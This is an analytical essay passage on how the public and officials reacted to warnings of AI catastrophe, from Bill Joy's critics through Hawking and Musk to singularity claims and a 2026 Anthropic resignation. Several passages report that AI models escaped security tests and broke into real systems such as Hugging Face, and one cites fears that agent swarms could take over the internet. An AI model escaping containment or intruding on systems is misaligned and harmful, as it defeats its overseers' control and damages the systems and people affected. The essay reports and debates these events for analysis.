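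Other replies were harsher. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos wrote that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter ones. He added that people still cannot say whether cars were good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to forgo. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), complained that Joy had not read those who had already thought about these dangers. More was attacking Joy's expertise on this subject, which is fair to question because a great software designer may know little about microbes.

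Brown and Duguid's social argument has held up better than their technical one. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language of a five-year-old. Within 25 years machines had learned to hold a conversation. But the public pressure Brown and Duguid described was real. Monsanto, for instance, had just suspended research on sterile seeds. Such pressure needs someone to start it, and Brown and Duguid knew this. They thought that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters those writers predicted, and they ended by thanking Joy for saying that there could be trouble ahead.

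### Physicists and the demon

In May 2014, four scientists used a Johnny Depp film about an uploaded mind as the occasion for a warning about AI in *The Independent*. Stephen Hawking, who was named in the headline, wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* argued that no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain, and that Good's feedback loop could follow. The four wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not simply promise to leave the lights on, yet it was treating AI in roughly that way. They expressed both kinds of alarm in one sentence, saying that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether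 it can be controlled at all."

Hawking was world-famous and had no AI company to promote, but he was not an expert in AI, and some readers noticed. In a discussion of the article on LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gather, one commenter gave the physicists' views little weight because they were well outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's signature.

That December, in answer to a question about new software for his speech system, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted, for balance, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also expected full AI within the next few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them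 or conceivably destroy them. The two disagreed less about the facts than the layout of the story suggested, and differed mainly in that Carpenter was betting on a good outcome while Hawking feared a bad one.

Elon Musk spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that he had warned "in no uncertain terms" of the biggest existential threat to mankind. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies such risks, gives a fuller quotation in which Musk sounds much less certain, saying "If I had to guess" and then "it's probably that." He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control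 the demon, and this comparison made the headlines.

Musk added money and celebrity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* said that when such a man worries, "the world listens." The article compared him to the comic-book inventor Iron Man and cited two books he had recommended on Twitter, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as his preparation. The investor Roger McNamee replied that worrying about AI seemed irrelevant next to government surveillance and unwinnable wars, and that people might pollute the earth beyond repair before anyone got AI to work. McNamee may have been right about priorities in 2014, but his reply was about timing, and it has weakened as the technology has improved.

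Ridicule became more organized in January 2016, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Gizmodo traced the choice to a 2015 open letter, signed by Hawking and Musk, from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* also lists both men among the named offenders. According to ITIF (2016), the alarmists won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees, ahead of campaigners against "killer robots" and a California governor who had vetoed a bill on radio tags. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, promptly conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and he found it hard to think of anyone who invested more than Musk in advancing AI. He objected that frightening talk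 would scare off funding. That objection concerns the effects of a warning, so Atkinson could be right even if the warning were true.

The sponsors had changed the debate but had not won it. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, observed that the debate had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, where headlines offered either doom or a reprieve from it. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, wrote that the idea of runaway superintelligence had more credence than a few years earlier, partly thanks to Tegmark, Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, though many computer scientists still fiercely resisted it. By then about 1,200 people in AI, including the founders of DeepMind, had endorsed 23 principles that Tegmark helped to draft. The critic Leonardo Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, was suspicious of who was involved, noting that people who popularize science are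 nearly always physicists and that the AI safety world followed this pattern "with an admixture of wealthy industrialists." His complaint was reasonable in the 2010s but became harder to sustain in 2023.

### Laughter in March, a signed sentence in May

On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. He then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky, who had just written in *Time* that without a halt "literally everyone on Earth will die." Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter immediately after his question.

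The laugh is hard to interpret because Doocy had phrased the question as a deadpan joke, and Jean-Pierre first complimented him on his delivery. When he went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she answered that the administration took the matter very seriously and had "a comprehensive process in place." A few exchanges later she thanked him for the drama and moved on. Asher (2023) reported the exchange in The Independent under a headline that mentioned the laugh. The exchange shows that a reporter could raise human extinction in that room, though a spokeswoman could still avoid discussing it.

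A month later, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton's early work on neural networks underlies today's AI, so Impett's complaint about physicists and industrialists did not apply to him. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he had left so he could speak freely about the dangers. Listeners often believe a statement because the speaker sacrificed something to make it. Hinton's sacrifice was real but limited, since he was 75, gave his age as another reason for retiring, and said that Google had behaved responsibly.

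On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the statement that Guterres later invoked. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories. In Entman's terms it is half a frame, because it names and ranks a problem but gives no cause or remedy. This allowed people who would never have agreed on a law to sign it. The statement was also so short that reporters had little to quote except the comparison with nuclear war.

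Critics answered within hours. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom had signed, so deferring to the most eminent experts could not settle the matter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to pose these risks and that talk of them drew attention from present harms. That autumn O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a similar case to policymakers in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. Others saw the executives' signatures as a business strategy.

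Governments acted anyway. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests. In November, seven months after the subject had been treated as a joke, the British government gathered 28 countries at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety.

### The mood turns in 2025

The political part of this shift did not last. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. The next month his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Atkinson had used the same word for Musk and Hawking nine years earlier, but he was at a think tank, while Vance was speaking for a government. Vance also told his listeners to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety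 rules.

In June 2025 Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, and went on to describe a future in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The essay still acknowledged the danger, saying that developers must first solve the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. But its title called the singularity gentle, and it treated wonders as things that people quickly get used to. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, had told Joy much the same over dinner in the late 1990s, when Joy went to him for advice. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy.

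Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot choose what it will want, and that a superintelligence with strange aims would have no reason to leave people alive. They want an international treaty to stop the work. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear but its conclusion hard to accept, and *New Scientist*'s thought it superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The science journalist Adam Becker, whose own fear was of the people building AI, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the book made no proper scientific case, under a headline that called people like Yudkowsky and Soares the "useful idiots" of AI doomsaying.

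The swing back was strongest among people in power. In October 2025 Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Three days later John Horgan explained why he no longer laughed at predictions of a singularity.

### What changed for John Horgan

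In 2008, the journalist Horgan called the singularity a religious vision and debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers at the Singularity Summit in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls reminding them that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. The audience laughed when he said that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip and that it was "a bummer".

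*John Horgan On The End Of Science* (Danaylov, 2010) describes Horgan as perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil and the singularity. In 2010 *The New York Times* ran a long article on Kurzweil's following. Horgan's reply in Scientific American, *Singularity Schtick*, notes that Bill Gates had praised Kurzweil's books, Peter Thiel was a fan, and Google's founders had helped set up a "Singularity University" where executives paid as much as $25,000 for a course. Horgan thought the newspaper was implying that an idea with so many accomplished admirers must have merit. He answered that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made resurrection and reincarnation no more credible. He also said that a fellow skeptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who argued that innovation was slowing, sounded as kooky as Kurzweil.

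Horgan's 2025 essay again lists rich men who believe in the singularity, keeping Thiel and adding Altman, Musk, Jeff Bezos and Andreessen. In 2010 he mentioned the believers' success to say that it proved nothing. Now it alarms him, because these men have the money to act on their beliefs and influence with a president who has cut regulation of AI. Horgan gives two reasons for taking the singularity seriously, "ChatGPT and Trump", and says that smirking is no longer enough. He explicitly stands by his 2008 description of the singularity as a pseudoscientific fantasy.

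These positions are compatible. A billionaire's belief is poor evidence about machines, but it is a good predictor of where the billionaire will invest. Even a false belief can do a lot of damage if the people who hold it run large companies. Horgan is also concerned about harms that don't require superintelligence, including pollution from data centres, lost jobs, surveillance and AI weapons.

His grounds for still rejecting the forecast are weaker. He writes that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, but drugs that release the immune system's brakes reached patients in 2011 and have since given some people with advanced melanoma years of life. He calls ChatGPT's abilities "automated-plagiarism", but a year later OpenAI's models solved open problems, which had no earlier solutions to copy. He admits that ChatGPT surprised him but treats this only as a reason to worry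 about AI's influence. It should also have made him a little less sure of his predictions about what AI cannot do. His list also groups together men who disagree sharply, since Musk has warned about AI for years and Andreessen dismisses such warnings.

### Becker, O'Sullivan and the case against the makers

Horgan credits much of his new outlook to Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, attributes to Musk, Bezos and Altman a vision of trillions of practically immortal people living in space, served by superintelligent machines. He argues that there is no good evidence that this will happen or that it should, and that the vision is a hunger for power disguised as concern for the future. He also criticizes longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Researchers have begun to study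 longtermism's following among the rich.

Horgan describes two film clips that Becker showed at a talk. In one, Bezos says that if humanity stays on Earth, it will have to cap its population and each person's energy use, and that moving into space solves the problem. Arithmetic supports Becker's impatience with this. If energy use grows by 3 percent a year, a supply a thousand times larger lasts only about 234 years longer, so moving into space would postpone the cap without removing it. In the other clip, Altman says that with a really powerful superintelligence, addressing climate change would not be particularly difficult. Horgan replies that the data centres needed to build it are making climate change worse in the meantime.

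The best answer to Becker is that he groups together superintelligence, immortality and space colonies, which appeal to many of the same people but rest on separate evidence. The case against cities on Mars has no bearing on what AI can do. The mathematics of 2026 makes "no good evidence" much harder to defend for AI than for the other two. Becker's worry about power doesn't depend on that claim, and if anything, men who want control are more worrying if the machines work.

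James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further and treats the warnings themselves as a means to power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he notes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are also building it. He argues that by warning of catastrophe, they make themselves indispensable guardians of the technology, a role that requires huge investment, light regulation and a few people in charge. Each company can then say that a less careful rival will get there first, so that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." In his view, even the usual forecast of five to twenty years suits them, because it is near enough to justify spending now and far enough off to set accountability aside.

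O'Sullivan's best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. He concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with financial interests. At the very least, the episode showed that a board with the formal power to restrain the company could not use it.

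He is less convincing when he argues that fear of extinction crowds out concern for warehouse workers, moderators and people under surveillance. He cites Biden's executive order as an example but grants that it also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination. Trump had also revoked the order almost eleven months before the essay appeared. When Doocy asked about the end of the world, Jean-Pierre pointed him to a document on civil rights and civil liberties. Also, not everyone who warns of disaster has something to sell. Joy wrote in 2000 that "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers", and neither Hinton after he left Google nor Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, fits the description of a guardian raising capital.

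O'Sullivan's moral argument also has a gap. He contrasts suffering that is "actual" with a superintelligence that "remains theoretical", but he never says how unlikely the catastrophe would have to be before it could safely wait. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 400 million deaths. Anyone who wants to put present suffering first has to argue that the chance is far smaller, or that such averages are a bad guide to action. O'Sullivan could make either case, and he is fairer to the other side than his tone suggests. He concedes that the rationalists around Yudkowsky clarified questions about control that later helped more practical work on safety, and that Bostrom organized a jumble of fears rigorously.

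The two camps differ less over remedies than over diagnoses. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies and public ownership of some computing power, which few of the laboratories have asked for. But he also suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He says that none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. Joy wanted international limits in 2000, and Musk suggested oversight "at the national and international level" just before he brought up the demon.

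## One claim mocked and one believed in 2026

Two claims about AI, made about six weeks apart in 2026, drew very different reactions. In late July Altman said that the singularity had arrived, and many commentators scoffed. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI might kill everyone. Several of his colleagues and several senators took him seriously, as did a Nobel laureate.

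### Five announcements of a singularity

Altman was late to the idea. The main statements came in this order:

- In early January Musk said on the podcast Moonshots that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole.
- On 31 January he made a smaller claim. Fortune (2026) reported his reaction to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another: "Just the very early stages of the singularity."
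- On 19 May Hassabis closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity."
- In July Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity."
- On 25 July the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

Musk announced the singularity, said within a month that it was only in its early stages, and then announced it again. Electrek (2026), a site that covers electric cars, compared such posts with his record of predictions. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at most mental work, would arrive by 2025. When it did not, he moved the date to 2026.

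Hassabis prepared his line more carefully. "We debated it back and forth" beforehand, he told Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. He gave modest reasons for it, which were that AI agents were becoming useful, AI was starting to write code properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. The line followed two hours of announcements about search, video tools and smart glasses, and Bonifield, in *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?*, remarked that the presentation had turned philosophical. In June, Hassabis said that people would realize ten years later that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He also asked for "smart regulation" and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories.

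That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from security tests and broken into real computer systems. OpenAI's models had broken into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk's July post was a reply to another post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face attack. The attack had become public only days before Altman's interview, so Musk's post and the interview came at almost the same time, although The Week dates a Musk post to a few weeks before the interview.

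Altman was the most cheerful of the three. He said he had waited for this his whole life and that it would be "awesome for the world". In ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, he recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss the moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

Reporters then gave different explanations of what had arrived. ABC7 News described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) described the moment when AI produces better results than humans can. It quoted Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, who thought Altman might be right because AI models could solve mathematical problems that people can't. Altman had a fair case under the second definition, at least in mathematics, and the proofs of that autumn have made it stronger. Whether he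 was right under the first depends on how much of the improvement the machines do themselves.

### What the critics objected to

Marcus did not see why Altman's remark was news, since Musk had said the same in January and had talked about a singularity as early as 2017. His complaint that no chief executive had defined the word was slightly unfair. Musk had called it a point of no return, and Hassabis told Albergotti that, as he understood the word, it "means the era that we're in". But these definitions don't help much. If the singularity is the present era, nobody could show that Hassabis was wrong to say it had begun. Marcus called "foothills" the safer claim.

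In a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had also listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and he thought current systems could do two at most. This is more useful than mockery because it shows what would change his mind, although he made the count before the autumn's proofs. He also pointed out that companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. That is a good reason to doubt that machines have taken over the economy, but AI could still be speeding up its own development inside a few laboratories while other employers hire as before.

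Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter gave the most detailed reply, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take Vinge's idea to have two parts: a machine that repeatedly improves itself, and one that exceeds human intelligence. On the first, they point out that a language model's billions of internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so it can't learn while it runs. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. To get a smarter one, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialist chips. In The Week, Bostrom similarly compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

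This doesn't answer Good, whose machine only had to design a better successor, not rewrite itself while running. Riemer and Peter grant that models already produce training data and write code for the software around them, but reply that a human still starts each round. That would hardly slow the process down if the person only had to press a button.

Their second objection is that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Pinker made nearly the same argument that autumn, and Alexander's answer to him applies here too. Their point about the break-in is stronger. They argue that the public mistakes a security failure for an awakening because chatbots talk like people, and that stories about an AI "going rogue" excuse OpenAI's engineering. A reader can accept this and still worry, since a company that fails to contain its present models may also fail to contain stronger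 ones.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that talk of a singularity was "all made up", as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* reports. The Week also lists him among the sceptics whom these claims provoked, but he can't have been replying to Altman, because Axios (2026) published the interview on 23 July, two days before Altman's podcast appeared. In the same interview he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) quotes him dismissing such futures as "science fiction".

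*"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that in March, Huang said he thought AGI had already been achieved. He was using the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition, a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang noted that Fridman hadn't asked for the company to last, which made the definition easier to meet. He then put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

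### A resignation and a number

Coxon, who is British, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he posted seven messages on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces in full. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that many executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. Coxon hoped companies would agree to slow down, and thought that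 preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon described self-improving superintelligence as a danger and never used the word "singularity". Altman had welcomed more or less the same prospect six weeks earlier.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within hours. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want.) "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger was describing the state of work he was in charge of, not leaking information or quitting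 in anger. Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (Good's feedback loop), which Anthropic had said was happening faster than it expected.

The two statements make different claims, though they are easily confused. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by about 2030, but he gave no probability and was reporting what others believed. Hubinger gave his own probability for the decade ending in 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the chance of disaster by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4 percent.

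Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less time than some readers may have thought. According to Insider.gr, he had spent three years at the two companies combined and had joined Anthropic only in 2026. But the headline of a Fortune report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), said he had spent three years at "the lab". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the affair, says that Coxon spent four months at Anthropic but also that he joined in July, which would make it about two. He was not a safety researcher either, but he was mainly reporting what his colleagues thought, and a few months among them would be enough to learn that.

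Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed. Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo counted 169 million views of the first one by 13 September.

### From Newsnight to the White House

On 9 September, BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize since leaving Google, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Derbyshire repeated this, and when he confirmed it, she said, "Wow… oh my God."

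In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), Hinton adds that putting the risk at 1 percent would be just as rash. He also says his timescale has shrunk again since 2023, to perhaps ten years or less.

The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected reactions to the clip, including fear of both AI and the people making it. One viewer wrote, "You know it's getting real when the anchors are breaking character." The singer Tanita Tikaram was more alarmed by the people running the industry, whom she called "psychos", and asked why anyone was handing them the future. Three years earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed when Doocy raised the same possibility.

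In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called on companies and governments to slow the pace at which AI becomes more capable. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo notes, he and Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

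The blogger seems too harsh in concluding that Amodei gave up nothing and changed nothing by agreeing. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Musk and Altman publicly shared his concerns, and Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons. Anybody could later check whether these promises were kept. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they also feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

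Trump responded on 14 September by posting that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocking the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also rejects. Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had made the argument over AI safety personal. The same day, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "The whole thing is a hoax."

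People usually give more credence to statements that go against the speaker's interests, as Hinton's did in 2023, but one of Trump's arguments treats them as suspicious. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance likewise felt "a bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them". This behavior does need explaining, but one possible explanation is that the executives mean what they say. Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that there was nothing to worry about.

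Trump had therefore dismissed fear of AI while encouraging people to fear those who voiced it. Some of his opponents warned about both AI and the industry developing it. On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly", a forum in Washington. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI. In a video posted the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that the people building AI themselves feared losing control of it. He also accused the industry's investors of backing Trump in exchange for "a free hand on AI policy".

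Sanders had already cited the builders' fears the day after Coxon resigned, when he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He believes their warnings but doesn't trust them to manage the danger, and the two positions are consistent. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and he preferred to have the companies take the lead on safety. Polls published that week suggested that much of the public was closer to Sanders's view.

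### Dismissal by October

Huang had never stopped dismissing the fears. Two days after Coxon's resignation, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, says in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that he thinks Huang is a sincere optimist who also profits from optimism, but that his story is "losing ground to the narrative grounded in fear".

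Accounts differ on how far Huang agreed with Trump during the phone call. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, writes that Huang did not use the word "hoax" and said only that the apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* presents him as agreeing because he told Trump "you saw through all of that". Both accounts can be accurate, since Huang could endorse Trump's view without repeating the word. Huang had also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

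By 18 September Huang was blunter, telling CBS that "there is a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he accepted concern about AI safety as legitimate but considered it an engineering problem, and that he suspected executives who predicted catastrophe of wanting relief from existing laws. He did not address Hubinger's claim, which runs to 2036. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, a figure of zero is especially hard to defend because it requires certainty. On 23 September *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported Huang's complaint that forecasts of doom "are hurtful."

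The government adopted some of the forecasters' vocabulary. On 19 September Trump said he would create an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. He later insisted on renaming AI "superintelligence", and the White House used the term in the title of its Accord on Super Intelligence. In October, Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reported Hinton's reply that a new name would not make AI any smarter. Hinton also responded to Trump's declaration that the industry could police itself, saying that the oil and asbestos companies would have liked that arrangement too.

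In the same interview, Hinton had to explain that he was not predicting extinction. If someone told you that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on it. The comparison leaves out what the passengers hope to gain from the journey, which Huang likes to talk about, and the fact that most people can't choose whether to board. Hinton had also begun to fear the people making AI. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* quotes his belief that Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but don't care, because they would rather have the money.

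There is little evidence that all this was public alarm wearing off. The prominent dismissals that autumn came from Trump, Huang and Pinker, none of whom had believed Coxon in September.

### Why Coxon and not Altman?

Coxon can also be compared with other researchers who had resigned with much the same message and attracted far less notice. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6 million views, according to paddo. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. A good explanation should account for both why people believed Coxon more readily than Altman and why Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's.

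| Possible explanation | Altman, July 2026 | Leike, 2024, and Sharma, early 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking out cost the speaker something | No obvious cost | Yes, a job | Yes, a job and unvested shares |
| A serving safety lead backed the claim with odds of extinction | No | No | Yes |
| AI models had recently broken into real systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time to the next national elections | Three months | Six and nine months | Eight weeks |

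Personal sacrifice could help explain why the public believed Coxon but mocked Altman, whose announcement made his own product look good. According to paddo, Coxon left before his first shares vested, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Leike and Sharma also gave up their jobs, so sacrifice can't explain the difference in reach between them and Coxon.

The break-ins could explain why a warning spread further in September 2026 than in 2024 or February, but they don't explain the mockery of Altman, who spoke only days after OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face. Marcus replied that a human at OpenAI had launched that test and that a physical firewall would have prevented the breach. Coxon called the same attack a warning shot. The attack is more obviously relevant to a claim about danger than to a claim about a wonderful new era.

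Hubinger's confirmation is consistent with both comparisons, and paddo thinks it explains them. Stanciuc's article, which already quotes Hubinger, went online just after midnight California time, so his reply could have helped the post spread overnight. But paddo overstates the contrast with earlier resignations by saying that they met with silence from inside the companies. Altman answered Leike in 2024 by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Few people remember that answer, perhaps because Altman gave no odds of extinction.

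A well-prepared launch may also explain the number of views. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive that quoted him, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This kind of preparation would have raised the number of views whether or not any colleague had replied.

Coxon's claim was also easier for a colleague to confirm than Altman's. Coxon was talking mainly about what people inside the laboratories believe, so Hubinger could support him by saying what he believed himself. Altman was making a claim about the world, which no colleague could confirm in that way and which everyone else could compare with their own surroundings. The audience therefore had good evidence that the researchers were sincerely afraid, but much less evidence that they were right.

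In July several leading figures, including Amodei, Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's summary, it said that society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. The statement probably mattered more to Coxon's colleagues than to the public. Someone who had signed it, or had watched a superior sign it, took a smaller risk by agreeing with him in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, calls what happened a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view start to express it once they see others doing so.

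The elections of 3 November help explain the politicians' interest. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that many voters objected to data centres near their homes and worried about jobs and their children's education, so candidates had reason to talk about AI anyway. Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause development. None of this explains why so many people read Coxon's post on the first night.

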